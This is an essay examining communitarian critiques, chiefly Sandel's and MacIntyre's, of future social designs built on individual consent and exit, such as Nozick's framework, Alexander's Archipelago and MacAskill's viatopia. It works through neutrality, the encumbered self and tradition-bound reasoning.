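# Communitarian and non-Western critiques of individual choice as the basis of a good future

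## Futures built on consent and exit, and what they assume

A choice-based future is a social order defended as good because individuals are free to choose how and with whom they live, whatever they choose. Its designers specify procedures and leave open the conception of the good, or view of what makes a life or a society worthwhile. People join communities by agreement and keep the power of exit, which includes both the right to leave and the practical means to do so. The idea belongs to liberalism, here the family of views that gives priority to individuals' freedom to form, pursue and revise their own ends.

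Critics from several traditions doubt that an order built on consent and exit is as open as it looks. Communitarians hold that people's communities are part of who they are and of what is good for them, and that politics should reflect this. Confucian and African philosophers have described persons in terms of their relationships. Indigenous peoples claim a right to give or refuse consent as peoples. Islamic and Buddhist thinkers question, in very different ways, how much authority an individual's will or preferences can have. If these critics are right, centering a system on individual choice already settles part of the question that its designers meant to leave open.

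Futures built on consent and exit appeal partly because people show no sign of agreeing about how to live. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) quotes the American philosopher's argument that people differ too much for any single community to be ideal for all of them. Past visions of an ideal society are also discouraging. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill observes that utopias from Plato's *Republic* onwards now look dystopian, though each generation felt sure of its own. Consent seems to avoid both problems. If everyone in a community agreed to be there and could leave tomorrow, nobody has forced its way of life on them or had to prove it correct.

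### Nozick's framework

Nozick set out his design in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In the earlier parts, he uses a theory of individual rights to defend a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and does little else. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, reads the last part as a separate argument for the same state, which critics would still have to answer if the theory of rights failed.

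The argument begins by supposing that anyone can create a world, inhabitants included, by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power, so each can stay or imagine a different world and move there. Nobody may stipulate what the imagined people prefer, since otherwise one could fill any world with people who adore it. A world is stable when none of its inhabitants can imagine another world they would rather live in and believe to be stable. Within the model, a world is a utopia if and only if it is stable.

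This definition relies entirely on the inhabitants' own standards. It covers only institutions, so, as Bader points out, a world could meet it and still be miserable in other respects. Because people rank worlds differently, there will be many utopias and no single world that is best for everyone.

To apply the model to the real world, Nozick replaces worlds with voluntary associations. Members can run their own community on any principles they like, strict or permissive, and the minimal state stops communities from forcing outsiders in. But moving house is harder than imagining a world, and real neighbours can coerce each other. People may stay in a community because they think it is the best one, or because leaving is too difficult. Bader therefore infers "utopian" from "stable" only where moving involves no expense or hardship and nobody is coerced. No actual community meets those conditions,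 so the fact that people stay is rather weak evidence that they have what they want.

People also cannot choose the framework itself. Nozick's "imperialists", who would spread their way of life by force, may found a community but may not conquer others. Bader defends this limit because everybody's preferences about their own community could in principle be satisfied at once, whereas preferences about how outsiders live conflict. The defence is good on its own terms, but someone who thinks a faith should order public life as a whole can have only a village of believers, within a surrounding order that treats the faith as one option among many.

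### Archipelago

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander proposed a more heavily governed version in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He starts from a weakness in "live and let live" liberalism, which overlooks how people's surroundings shape their choices. A tobacco billboard does not directly injure or rob anyone, yet more people smoke where billboards stand, and Alexander could not keep his diet while colleagues left open boxes of donuts in the doctors' lounge. But once such indirect harms count as grounds for a ban, every faction can find some in its enemies' way of life, and the conflicts that liberalism had calmed start again.

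His answer is an imaginary chain of islands where groups of like-minded people found colonies, each with a charter that newcomers accept before they enter. A central authority, UniGov, forbids war, limits pollution that crosses borders and keeps out media that a community does not want. Above all, it guarantees exit. Anyone can ask at a UniGov embassy for a free ticket elsewhere, and UniGov will destroy a city that tries to stop them from leaving.

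A right to leave means little to a child who has never heard of anywhere else, so UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends every child a teacher with a list of the other communities, instructions for leaving and "a basic non-brainwashed view of the world". It may also charge extra tax to people who receive expensive schooling from a community and move away before paying for it. Alexander notes the likeness to Nozick and says that UniGov does very little apart from these provisions for children and taxes. But the provisions are substantial. A sect that wants its children to grow up unaware of alternatives would find the compulsory class a serious intrusion, and without the class those children would have little real ability to leave.

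Alexander did not offer the islands as a practical plan. He notes that Americans can already move between fifty states with different laws, but few do so for political reasons because property, friends, family and jobs keep them where they are. He favours small steps in the same direction, mainly through subcultures and online groups. He also hoped that conservatives who want strong communities would like the scheme as much as liberals do. Archipelago leaves plenty of room for community, as long as each adult member can treat belonging as a choice and give it up if they wish.

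### Viatopia

MacAskill's proposal concerns the period in which people may build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. He calls his goal viatopia, a condition that society passes through on its way to a future close to the best possible, even though nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He contrasts it with utopianism, which fixes the destination now, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which doesn't help people decide which to tackle first when many huge problems arrive together. MacAskill (2025) had already warned in *Better Futures* that committing today to one vision of the ideal future "would be a great mistake".

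To describe the waystation he adapts a term from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's primary goods are things that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are things that benefit a society whatever future its people are aiming at, and in Forethought's essay he names five candidates:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
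- enough coordination to keep out of wars and other contests that destroy more than anyone wins
- the capacity to profit from trade
- a very small risk of catastrophe

MacAskill then adds conditions that would help a society steer. It should keep many different futures possible and cultivate people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values. Its deliberations should let better arguments win over time, its decision procedures should help people realize what they value, and the whole structure should be hard to overturn. He presents all this as provisional.

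Viatopia is less individualist than Nozick's framework or Archipelago. Its goods belong to a society, much of the steering is collective, and it does not list a right of exit. It is a choice-based future only in the looser sense that it protects the power to choose while postponing the choice. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar distinction between "liberal pluralist" futures, where liberty and exit may be permanent commitments, and "waypoint" futures such as viatopia, where options are kept open for the sake of a transition.

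It is hard to say how widely people hold such views. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, claims that Nozick's vision has arguably become "the closest to a consensus view" of a desirable society after artificial general intelligence, and he treats viatopia as a descendant of that vision. This is his reading of the literature from a small group of progress-studies, AI-alignment, rationalist and effective-altruist writers. The *Mapping* survey gives a more mixed picture, in which liberal pluralism is one of five overlapping clusters. It lists how to develop positive visions from religious thought and non-Western philosophy as an open question.

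### Two senses of neutrality

Defenders of these designs often call them neutral, a word with two easily confused meanings. A law has neutrality of justification if its defence does not assume that any conception of the good is better than another. It has neutrality of effect if it leaves every conception of the good equally easy to live by. Suppose a law lets anyone leave a monastery or a shopping district at any time. Lawmakers can defend it without saying that prayer is better than shopping or the reverse, so it can be neutral in justification. It is not neutral in effect, because the shopping district does well even if it sees different customers every day, while the monastery needs people who will keep a vow through the years when they would rather break it, and the law removes one means of holding them to it.

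Few liberals have promised neutrality of effect, and almost no policy would meet that standard. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten points out that even the basic liberties put boring and unpopular ways of life at a disadvantage, compared with a regime that locks people into them, and that liberals feel no duty to compensate. Neutrality of justification, by contrast, permits too much. A government could satisfy it while establishing a church, if its only reason was that citizens would then obey more readily and it took no view on whether the church's teaching is true. Patten prefers to ask whether the state treats rival conceptions of the good alike, as a town does when it opens a field to softball and cricket on the same terms, even if there are too few cricketers for a game. The law on leaving would presumably pass his test as well.

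Most liberals already grant that monasteries shrink when people have a right to leave. This may still be a serious loss, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* reports Joseph Raz's fear that strict neutrality would endanger many cherished parts of a culture. But to show that liberals have broken their own promise of neutrality, a critic has to show that their justification for the right to leave relies on a conception of the good.

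In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) asks which principles free and rational persons, each concerned to further their own interests, would accept in an initial position of equality. In this "original position" the parties choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their class, talents or conception of the good, and so they reason about primary goods such as liberties, opportunities and income. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, disputes that these goods are neutral. In the 1980s Michael Sandel, Alasdair MacIntyre, Charles Taylor and Michael Walzer, usually grouped as communitarians, attacked Rawls's way of thinking on several grounds. Sandel argued that it depends on an "unencumbered self", a person prior to and separable from every aim and attachment. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) treated the charge of bias towards individualism as a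 misunderstanding. Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, distinguished three versions of the charge and found that each misread liberalism, though he granted that the critics had raised important questions about state, society and culture that both sides had ignored.

The charge predates that debate. In 1973 Thomas Nagel objected that the original position presupposes an individualistic conception of the good, on which the best thing to wish for is the unimpeded pursuit of one's own path. Patten can accept this objection and keep his position, because he rests neutrality on a value he openly calls non-neutral: a fair opportunity for each person to pursue the conception of the good they actually hold. According to *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*, Charles Larmore found a comparable structure in John Stuart Mill, whose principles he read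 as neutral between ways of life but justified by the controversial value of individuality. Patten's position is coherent, but people who do not share its underlying value need a reason to accept that value, and an appeal to neutrality cannot provide one.

### What the designs assume

Nozick's framework and Archipelago rely on all the assumptions below, and viatopia relies on some of them. Defenders can often use weaker versions than those stated here.

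1. The chooser is separable from her ends. She can step back from any aim or attachment, her present community included, and compare it with others, as the inhabitants of Nozick's imagined worlds do.

2. She has standards that do not depend on a tradition. UniGov's class for children supposes a view of the world that belongs to no community in particular, and MacAskill's hope that better arguments will win supposes that people can recognise a better argument across moral traditions.

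3. Goods have their value one person at a time. Nozick's test for a good community is whether each member, taken singly, would rather be somewhere else.

4. Exit leaves communities intact. The person who goes changes her own life, while those who stay keep what they had. Alexander's tax on departing families is a small admission that this can fail, and communities may fray in ways that no tax repairs.

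5. The individual is the unit of rights and consent. When a daughter asks the embassy for a ticket, neither her family nor her people has any say, and a people as such has no standing to refuse the framework.

6. The will is a source of authority. Arrangements bind because someone agreed to them. A divine or moral law that binds people whether they agree or not can enter the design only as the preference of those who believe in it.

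7. A lasting self owns its preferences. Bader explains that Nozick's model has to hold preferences fixed, because otherwise the standard shifts along with the thing it measures and no ranking of communities results. The person who chooses must also be the one who later lives with the choice, and her wants must be hers in a sense that gives them weight, a premise that attempts to align AI systems with human preferences often share. Alexander's donuts already put some pressure on it, since what he wanted depended on what lay open on the table.

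## Whether people can stand apart from the ends they choose

To compare communities, a person has to step back, at least for a while, from her own. The political philosopher Michael Sandel doubts that people can step back as far as liberal theory requires. He made this case against Rawls in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) and restated it in the essay *The Procedural Republic and the Unencumbered Self* (1984). Sandel supports individual rights and does not want everyone to share the same values. Michael Rosen explains in *Liberalism, Republicanism and the Public Philosophy of American Democracy* that Sandel is uncomfortable with the label "communitarian" because it suggests that a community's values should set the limits of what an individual can claim.

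### Sandel's argument

Rawls holds that the right is prior to the good. Farrelly (2004), in *Contemporary Political Theory*, shows the appeal of this view by imagining a society that defines the good as material prosperity and the right as whatever produces the most of it. Its government might limit how many children people have, or force them into jobs they do not want because the jobs suit their abilities. Rawls rules out such policies by settling people's rights first and letting them pursue the good within those limits.

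Sandel's quarrel with Rawls is not about whether rights should outweigh the general welfare. He denies that anyone can justify those rights without relying on a conception of the good. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Principles of justice can be independent of every conception of the good only if people are choosers first, with identities that do not depend on what they choose.
2. A person like that could have no constitutive attachments, meaning ties that are part of who she is and not just things she has or chose.
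3. Real people do have constitutive attachments.
4. The principles therefore rest on a false account of the person, and the priority of the right loses its support.

The chooser in this argument is the unencumbered self. Sandel explains that for such a self there is always "a distinction between the values I have and the person I am", in a passage that the libertarian critic David Gordon quotes in *The Trouble with Sandelism* (The Mises Review, 2005). This person is complete before she adopts any aim. She may care passionately about her projects, but none of them could matter so much that giving it up would call into question who she is.

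Sandel thinks the idea of an unencumbered self gets people's deepest ties wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* quotes his remark that people think of themselves "as members of this family or community or nation or people", and they mostly did not choose these memberships. When they reflect on how to live, they are often finding out what they already care about. Sandel also rejects the unencumbered self as an ideal, because he thinks someone who could shed any attachment and remain exactly who she was would lack character.

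Sandel finds the same problem in Rawls's difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Rawls defends it partly by arguing that nobody deserves their natural talents, or the luck of living where those talents pay well. Sandel agrees, but he argues that even if a surgeon doesn't deserve her talent, it doesn't follow that society does. Rawls can call her talent a common asset only if some group holds it in common, but his theory starts from separate individuals.

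Rawls could answer that taxing the surgeon uses her talents, not her, for other people's ends. That answer works only if she is entirely separate from her talents, which brings back the unencumbered self. Sandel would say instead that the tax avoids using her only if she and the worst off already belong to a community whose purposes she regards as her own, because she is then contributing to those purposes. He argues that Ronald Dworkin's defence of affirmative action also needs an existing bond among citizens.

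Gordon accuses Sandel of inconsistency because Sandel separates people from their talents when he criticises the market but refuses to separate them from their ends when he criticises Rawls.

The charge is weaker than it looks, because a trait such as height can be thoroughly a person's own without her deserving it. Sandel's solution also has a drawback. If redistribution depends on an existing sense of community, people who share only a right to move between communities may owe one another rather little.

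### Rawls's political reply

Sandel relies heavily on a sentence in *A Theory of Justice* where Rawls writes that the self is prior to its ends. Rosen and Gordon both note that, in context, Rawls is denying that people have one dominant end, such as pleasure, by which they measure everything else. Rosen also points out that Rawls says elsewhere in the book that "we choose between future desires in the light of our existing desires". On this reading, people can revise their aims, but they always hold other aims while doing so.

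In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1985) himself answered that his theory is political, not metaphysical. He thought that no general moral doctrine or theory of the self could now serve as the public basis for justice in modern democracies, which grew out of the Wars of Religion. His account of the person describes citizens for the purposes of public institutions and leaves open what people fundamentally are. People can reason behind the veil of ignorance without believing they are bare choosers, just as they can play Monopoly without believing they are landlords.

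Rawls also accepted that people may find it unthinkable to see themselves apart from their faith or loyalties. A religious conversion can change who someone is, as it did for Saul of Tarsus on the road to Damascus, but a citizen who converts today keeps the same rights and legal duties. Barman and Panda (2025) defend Rawls in *Reassessing the Self*, arguing that Sandel confuses moral personhood with the hypothetical original position.

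Sandel replied that he had never taken the original position for a description of real people, and that he could state his objection using only the account of the person in the last part of Rawls's book. He also thought the political version created a new difficulty, because a woman who cannot see herself apart from her faith at home needs a reason to set it aside when she votes. In *The Constitution of the Procedural Republic*, Sandel (1997) gives the example of *Roe v. Wade*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a right to abortion while claiming to take no position on when life begins. He thinks the right depended on a moral judgment that the Court should have defended openly.

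Rawls's reply defeats the claim that liberals must believe in an unencumbered self. Rosen suggests a simpler basis for neutrality, that it is fair to treat people's values equally when they conflict. But fairness is a value too, as Patten admits about his own version of neutrality, and Sandel is right that liberals still owe the believing voter a reason to put fairness first.

### Whether the ability to re-examine is enough

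Kymlicka argues in *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989) that liberals need only make a more modest claim: "no end or goal is exempt from possible re-examination". A woman who questions her religion can rely on her marriage and her sense of honesty while she does so, and she may later question the marriage too. She always needs some ends in place, though not any particular one. She is comparing one life full of commitments with another, so she never has to judge from the standpoint of a self that has none.

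To show why the ability to question one's ends matters, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who lives under oppressive ideas of what a good wife and mother is. It says that denying her the freedom to question those ideas would be unjust. The entry then considers the reply that communitarians need only identify one attachment so deep that nobody could give it up without serious psychological harm. Possible examples are a child's tie to her mother and an Inuit person's identity as an Inuit.

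Even if such attachments exist, they do little to weaken the case for liberal rights, which also bring security and political stability. A person who cannot imagine leaving her people loses nothing directly when the law allows her to leave. She can lose something when institutions encourage her to re-examine her attachments, as UniGov's compulsory class does.

In *Communitarian Critics of Liberalism* (1985), Amy Gutmann argues that Sandel presents a false choice between people being entirely free of given ends and being entirely bound by them. Dagger (1999), in *The Sandelian Republic and the Encumbered Self*, makes a similar objection and adds that Sandel confuses the self in general with the particular person. All selves may share a capacity to choose, while each person's history makes her who she is.

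Sandel thinks people can gain some distance from their history by reflecting on it, but only provisionally and never completely. In his 1997 lecture he speaks of "multiply situated selves", who have to find their way among obligations to family, town, nation and the wider world. This view is hard to distinguish from Kymlicka's, in which people revise some commitments while relying on others. The remaining disagreement is about priorities. Communitarians are more willing to put people's interest in a shared life ahead of their interest in choosing when the two conflict.

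### Many choices and little power

By the early 1990s philosophers had largely stopped arguing about the liberal self, and Sandel had turned to a political question. He calls the United States a procedural republic, a society that puts fair procedures and individual rights ahead of any shared purpose. There, being free means pursuing one's own ends and respecting other people's right to do the same. Sandel prefers an older republican idea that being free means sharing in self-government. On this view, citizens need to know something about public affairs and care about the whole community, so a government cannot be neutral about their character.

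The history of American antitrust law shows the difference. Louis Brandeis, a reformer who later joined the Supreme Court, wanted to break up monopolies so that citizens could control the economy democratically. He was willing to let shoppers pay more for razors if this kept small local shops in business. Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division from 1938 to 1943, brought far more cases than Brandeis's generation had seen, but he brought them to keep prices down for customers.

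Exit gives people roughly the power of customers. Someone who dislikes how her island is run can move to another, but however many islands she can choose from, she may have no share in governing any of them. Defenders of exit can fairly answer that nothing stops people from founding self-governing communities, but such communities would still have no say over matters that UniGov or Nozick's minimal state settles for everyone.

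Sandel claims that Americans have gained rights while losing control of the forces that govern their lives. His evidence is mostly that the two happened together, and he allows that the global economy may be partly responsible for the loss of control. But the distinction between having choices and having power holds even if his history is wrong, so a designer who wants people to have both will have to provide power as well as choices.

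Self-government has dangers, some of which Sandel conceded when he took questions after the lecture. Americans once used republican arguments to deny people the vote, claiming that only some had the necessary virtues. Including everyone removes that injustice but increases the danger of coercion, since the state then has to shape everyone's character. In 1940 the Supreme Court let a school expel two children of Jehovah's Witnesses for refusing to salute the flag, though it reversed itself in a similar case three years later. Sandel is unenthusiastic about compulsory salutes, but Dagger warns that Sandel undermines liberal principles on which he implicitly relies. Such principles are needed to protect those children from a school board that requires the salute.

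### What the chooser already cares about

A truly unencumbered self could not use Nozick's framework, because she would have no reason to choose a monastery over a fishing village or a large city. Nozick's choosers have settled preferences, so his design requires only that people can treat their attachments as considerations to weigh. Even this is a lot to require. A devout Catholic, for example, may look for the best place to live as a Catholic without treating her faith as one more consideration to weigh. The framework can serve her well if there are several Catholic communities, but it has less to offer someone attached to one valley or to two particular people.

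Designers may not avoid the problem by supplying things meant to be useful whatever people care about, such as Rawls's primary goods. Nagel's charge of individualism in *Rawls on Justice* (1973) applies directly to these goods, because they are less useful to people who believe that a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society. More liberty and income will help a person with a private plan of life much more than they help someone who hopes to live in a society united in worship, because her neighbours may use the same liberty to stay away. In *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973), Adina Schwartz described a socialist who believes that wealth beyond a modest level would harm her.

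Rawls had already observed in *A Theory of Justice* that nobody has to accept more of these goods than they want. That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to live simply among richer neighbours, but it does not help someone who objects to living in a rich society, since she cannot decline her neighbours' wealth.

MacAskill's "societal primary goods" avoid part of the objection, because they belong to societies and could serve a nation of monks as well as one of merchants. A low risk of catastrophe and enough coordination to prevent war would help almost any way of life. It is less clear that abundance and technological capability would. In a farming village where neighbours build one another's barns because nobody can manage alone, much of the solidarity may come from need. An abundant society could let the villagers carry on, but their barn-raising would become a pastime. A village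 also cannot easily decline to live in a technologically advanced world, the way one person can give her money away.

Viatopia's emphasis on reflection raises a separate difficulty, because a society that keeps many futures open has to treat its present aims as revisable. This applies Kymlicka's principle to everyone at once. People who are certain of their faith may see a long period of collective reflection as a delay in doing what they already know to be right. MacAskill calls his proposal provisional, so he could revise its list of goods, but it would hardly be a viatopia without the reflection.

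### A daughter and her parents

Suppose a woman lives near her parents on one of Alexander's islands. Her father is going blind, and her mother cannot look after him alone. The woman could move to a colony on another island, where she would have the work she trained for and neighbours she would like better, and UniGov would pay for the journey.

A clerk applying a consent rule would ask whether she knows her options, whether anyone is threatening her and whether the new colony will take her. He would then record either that she left voluntarily or that she preferred to stay. Either record would be accurate but would leave out most of what she is thinking about.

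In a lecture transcribed by VoiceTube, Sandel distinguishes duties owed to every human being, obligations people take on by agreement, and obligations of solidarity, which come with belonging to a particular family or community. The clerk can record the daughter's obligation to care for her parents only as a strong preference, but it is an obligation of solidarity, since she never agreed to it and does not owe the same care to every elderly couple.

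Sandel made a similar complaint about a 1985 Supreme Court case. The Court struck down a law that let Sabbath observers take their Sabbath as their weekly day off, and Justice O'Connor reasoned that every employee would value the right to pick a day. Sandel answered that Sabbath observers do not pick their day. Rosen is less sure that they deserve special treatment, because an unbeliever may also feel obliged to spend Sundays with his family. Even a man who just wants to watch football should perhaps not lose out because he chose what he values.

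A liberal can say that the daughter's reasons are none of the clerk's business. This seems right when the question is whether she may leave. An official with the power to weigh her duty could also hold her to it, and she may have good reason to ask why the task fell to her and not her brother.

The omission matters more when somebody uses the clerk's records to judge how well people are living. Nozick's test of stability would also leave out the daughter's reasons. She can imagine a world in which her father sees perfectly well, but the man in it would be an imagined man who resembled her father, and her obligation is to her actual father. So she stays, and in the model she is no different from a neighbour who stays because he likes the beach.

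Someone who knew why she was staying could do more for her. UniGov might pay for a nurse, or the colony might admit all three of them or keep her place open for some years. None of this would restrict her right to leave. It might not make her decision any easier either, since her parents can still need their daughter after a nurse takes over the work. She may be right to go and still let them down, even though she has all the consent the rule requires.

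## Whether judging a way of life requires a tradition

The daughter has lived on her own island for years, but she knows the colony only from UniGov's list and perhaps a short visit. To compare the two, she needs a standard of what makes a place good to live in. A choice-based future depends on the assumption that she can find a standard that belongs to neither place.

The Scottish-born philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought that a person could not judge a way of life without a tradition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he began as a Marxist, wrote for years as an atheist, and from 1984 called himself a Thomist, a follower of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. He begins his argument in *After Virtue* (1981) by asking why modern moral disputes never seem to end.

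### Moral argument without a shared background

MacIntyre's *After Virtue* opens with a scene from a science-fiction novel (Dallas Baptist University, *After Virtue, 3rd edition*). A catastrophe has wiped out science. Later generations collect half-burnt pages and argue about "mass" and "gravity", but they have lost the theories and experiments that once settled such arguments. MacIntyre thinks people now use words like "duty" and "justice" in much the same way. In older moral systems, Aristotle's above all, these words belonged to an account of what human beings could become if they lived well, and people could test a moral claim against that account. A reviewer in Partisan Review (1984) wrote that once philosophers rejected this account, they could build only on people's existing desires and a free subject who chooses his own ends. The reviewer thought these too meagre to replace what was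 lost.

In the abortion debate, for example, one side holds that killing a human being is always wrong, and the other that women have a natural right to decide. Emotivists claim that such statements only express approval or disapproval. *The Master Argument of MacIntyre's After Virtue* objects that if both sides are just voicing their feelings, it is odd that neither can concede anything to the other. MacIntyre thinks this happens because they argue from concepts with no common measure. In his view, emotivism is wrong about what moral words mean but right about how people now use them, which is to put pressure on one another.

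He probably overstates the disorder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hardly anyone defends slavery, genocide or torture in international debate. Kellow (1998), in *The Communitarian Critique of Liberalism*, also questions how deep the conflict between moral concepts goes. Still, people who agree about torture can disagree about whether a life of prayer is better than a life of trade, which is closer to the daughter's question.

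### Chess and candy

MacIntyre next looks at activities in which people do still settle arguments about what is good, which he calls practices. In *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an extract from the book, he defines a practice as a complex, cooperative, socially established activity with its own standards of excellence. By trying to meet those standards, people obtain goods that belong to the activity, and over time they extend their abilities and their idea of what the activity is for. His examples include chess, architecture, farming, physics, painting and family life, but not tic-tac-toe or bricklaying.

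MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a bright seven-year-old who has little interest in learning but badly wants candy. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. While candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. Later, one hopes, the child comes to care about the analysis, imagination and competition that chess involves, and if he cheats then, he defeats only himself.

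In MacIntyre's example of a child who plays chess for candy, the candy is an external good because the child could get it in other ways, just as adults can get money and status by many routes. What he comes to enjoy in chess is an internal good, which he can get only from chess or a game very like it. MacIntyre says that people recognise internal goods by taking part, and that those who lack the experience are "incompetent thereby as judges". Learners also have to accept the best existing standards before they can criticise them. MacIntyre thinks that someone new to music will never learn to appreciate Bartók's last quartets unless he admits that he can't yet judge music.

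### What a list of communities leaves out

UniGov's teacher can give a child accurate information about wages, housing and working hours on every island. These are mostly external goods, which are easy to compare because people everywhere want them. The teacher can also report that the monks on one island sing seven times a day, but she cannot convey what the singing is like for someone who has done it for ten years, and a child who has never sung may reasonably see it as a drawback.

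Reading the islands' charters would not help much. A charter describes an institution, and MacIntyre observes that although practices could not last long without institutions, institutions such as chess clubs, universities and hospitals have to concern themselves with money, power and status.

If he is right, a menu favours communities whose attractions are easy to describe. Outsiders can still learn something by watching how members treat one another or asking a friend who has joined. External goods can also lead people to internal ones, as the candy got the child to the chessboard. Somebody might move to a fishing colony for the wages and discover that she loves the work. But her decision to move would be very weak evidence that fishing was the better life for her, because she made it before she knew what that life had to offer.

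MacIntyre allows that outsiders can learn to judge a practice. He writes that a judge of painting must be a painter or "someone willing to learn systematically what the painter has to teach". UniGov could therefore pay for people to spend a year in a community before they join. This would help a good deal with chess, farming or choral singing, but less with goods that take decades to appear or that depend on giving up the option to leave. A couple who live together for a trial year learn a lot about each other, but they don't learn what it is like to have promised to stay. A trial member also has to stop judging the community by the standards she brought with her, at least for a while. And nobody has enough years to try many islands.

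Suppose she spends one year with the monks and another with the fishing crews. She can now judge each life fairly well by its own standards. But knowing what makes a good monk or a good skipper does not settle whether she should become either.

### Stories and traditions

MacIntyre thinks she should ask how each would fit into her life as a whole. He argues that people understand what they do by placing it in a story whose beginning they did not write. In a passage that Kellow quotes, he writes, "We enter upon a stage which we did not design". Her search for a good life is also part of the story, and she learns more about what a good life is as she searches.

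For MacIntyre, a person's story includes inherited debts. He criticises the American who says he never owned any slaves, and the German born after 1945 who thinks that what Nazis did to Jews has no bearing on his relations with Jews of his own age. Each cuts himself off from a past that still affects his relations with other people. Nozick's imagined inhabitants have no such past, because they are created with their preferences already formed. For real people, the same move between communities can be a fresh start, a return or a desertion, and a ranking of the communities would not show which. A liberal may still ask why people should be bound by an inheritance they did not request. MacIntyre's examples are persuasive about the aftermath of great wrongs, but they do less to show that a fisherman's son has a duty to fish.

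People draw on a tradition to work out which debts and goods matter. MacIntyre defines a tradition as an argument extended over time, not a fixed set of customs. Its members argue partly about the good they are pursuing together. Doctors, for example, have disagreed for centuries about what good medicine is, and a new doctor joins that argument when she learns the work.

### Liberalism as one tradition among others

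In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre extended this account to reasoning. He traced several Western traditions from Homer to the Scottish Enlightenment and concluded that each had developed its own view of justice and its own standards for what counts as a good reason. He argued that nobody can reason about justice from outside every tradition.

MacIntyre argues that liberals, too, judge ways of life from within a tradition. Liberalism began as a revolt against tradition in the name of principles that any rational person would accept. But liberals argued for generations about what those principles were without reaching a conclusion, and this debate became a tradition of its own. MacIntyre argues that this tradition has its own conception of the good, in which the highest good is maintaining a social order where individuals can pursue whatever they prefer.

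Liberals can easily overlook this because a liberal culture tends to treat conflicts with liberalism as conflicts within it, as Leadership University's *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre* describes. If an islander argues that gambling degrades people everywhere, UniGov can offer her an island without casinos, but that treats her claim about how everyone should live as a preference about where she lives.

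UniGov's compulsory class has a similar problem, because its teachers have to describe each community in some vocabulary. Even the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, a sharp critic of MacIntyre, grants in a 1989 review for The New York Review of Books that traditions divide up human experience differently. Her example is the Christian concept of the "will", which has no exact equivalent in ancient Greek thought.

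MacIntyre sees nothing wrong with belonging to a tradition, since he thinks everyone who reasons about such questions does. He denies only that liberals can judge neutrally between traditions. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends UniGov as neutral, but not for Patten, who already admits that his neutrality rests on a value that others may reject. Kellow replies that MacIntyre wrongly expects citizens to hold liberal principles the way earlier people held a faith. This is close to Rawls's political reply to Sandel.

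### How one tradition can defeat another

MacIntyre argued that people can have good reasons for preferring one tradition to another, even if every standard belongs to some tradition. He drew on an idea from a 1977 essay on the philosophy of science. He read Thomas Kuhn as saying that a scientific revolution puts everything in question at once, which leaves no rational path from the old theory to the new. He preferred Imre Lakatos's view that a new theory is progress when it accounts for both the promise and the failure of the old one.

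He thought moral traditions could compete in the same way. A tradition enters an epistemological crisis when its members run into problems they cannot solve with its resources, and can see by their own standards that they are failing. They may then find in a rival tradition both a solution and an explanation of why they got stuck. If they accept them, they have judged their tradition by standards they already held, so they need no neutral standard.

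In her review, Nussbaum illustrates this with Copernican astronomy. The Copernicans solved problems that astronomers who put the earth at the centre could not, and they could still keep much of Aristotle's biology. She also cites a law from Cyme, a Greek city in Asia Minor, under which a prosecutor automatically won a murder case if he produced enough witnesses who were his own relatives. Aristotle called the law extremely stupid. The people of Cyme could have seen what was wrong with it without adopting a foreign morality, because it relied on bad evidence and fitted poorly with their other beliefs about justice.

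This partly answers the charge of relativism. MacIntyre holds that experience can refute a tradition, but he concedes that it seldom does. Members of two moral traditions may disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, whereas astronomers could at least agree on where a planet appeared in the sky. If half the novices leave the monks' island, a visitor may see a failing community, while the abbot sees a calling that was never meant for everyone. When MacIntyre asks how someone with no tradition should decide between several, he first answers, "that will depend upon who you are and how you understand yourself". That may be right, but it gives the daughter no method for choosing.

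Even converts, who judge a tradition before they belong to it, start from an earlier one. MacIntyre himself changed his beliefs so often that a commentator quoted in *The Limits of Liberalism* found his capacity for faith more remarkable than his capacity for doubt. *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) describes how someone can rationally move to another tradition when it has the resources to resolve a crisis in her own. She brings a question that her old community could not answer, and she can check whether the new one does better.

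Converts show that outsiders can judge a tradition well enough to join it, but not that anyone can do so without a tradition of her own. They also have an advantage over someone comparing options with no particular aim, because they know what they are looking for. Their later contentment is weaker evidence of a good choice than it seems, because they measure it partly by the standards of the community they joined.

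### Authority and small communities

Nussbaum doubts that MacIntyre trusts argument as much as his theory requires. He defends the Scots who kept the philosopher David Hume out of a university chair in Edinburgh on religious grounds, and he speaks favourably of religious tests for academic posts. He claims that Aquinas's Christianity has proved superior to its rivals, but he never explains why a follower of Aristotle should accept the doctrine of original sin. Nussbaum argues that MacIntyre fills this gap with the authority of the Church, which can define orthodoxy and suppress dissent, and that he then justifies this authority by pointing to human sinfulness. She seems right that this reasoning is circular.

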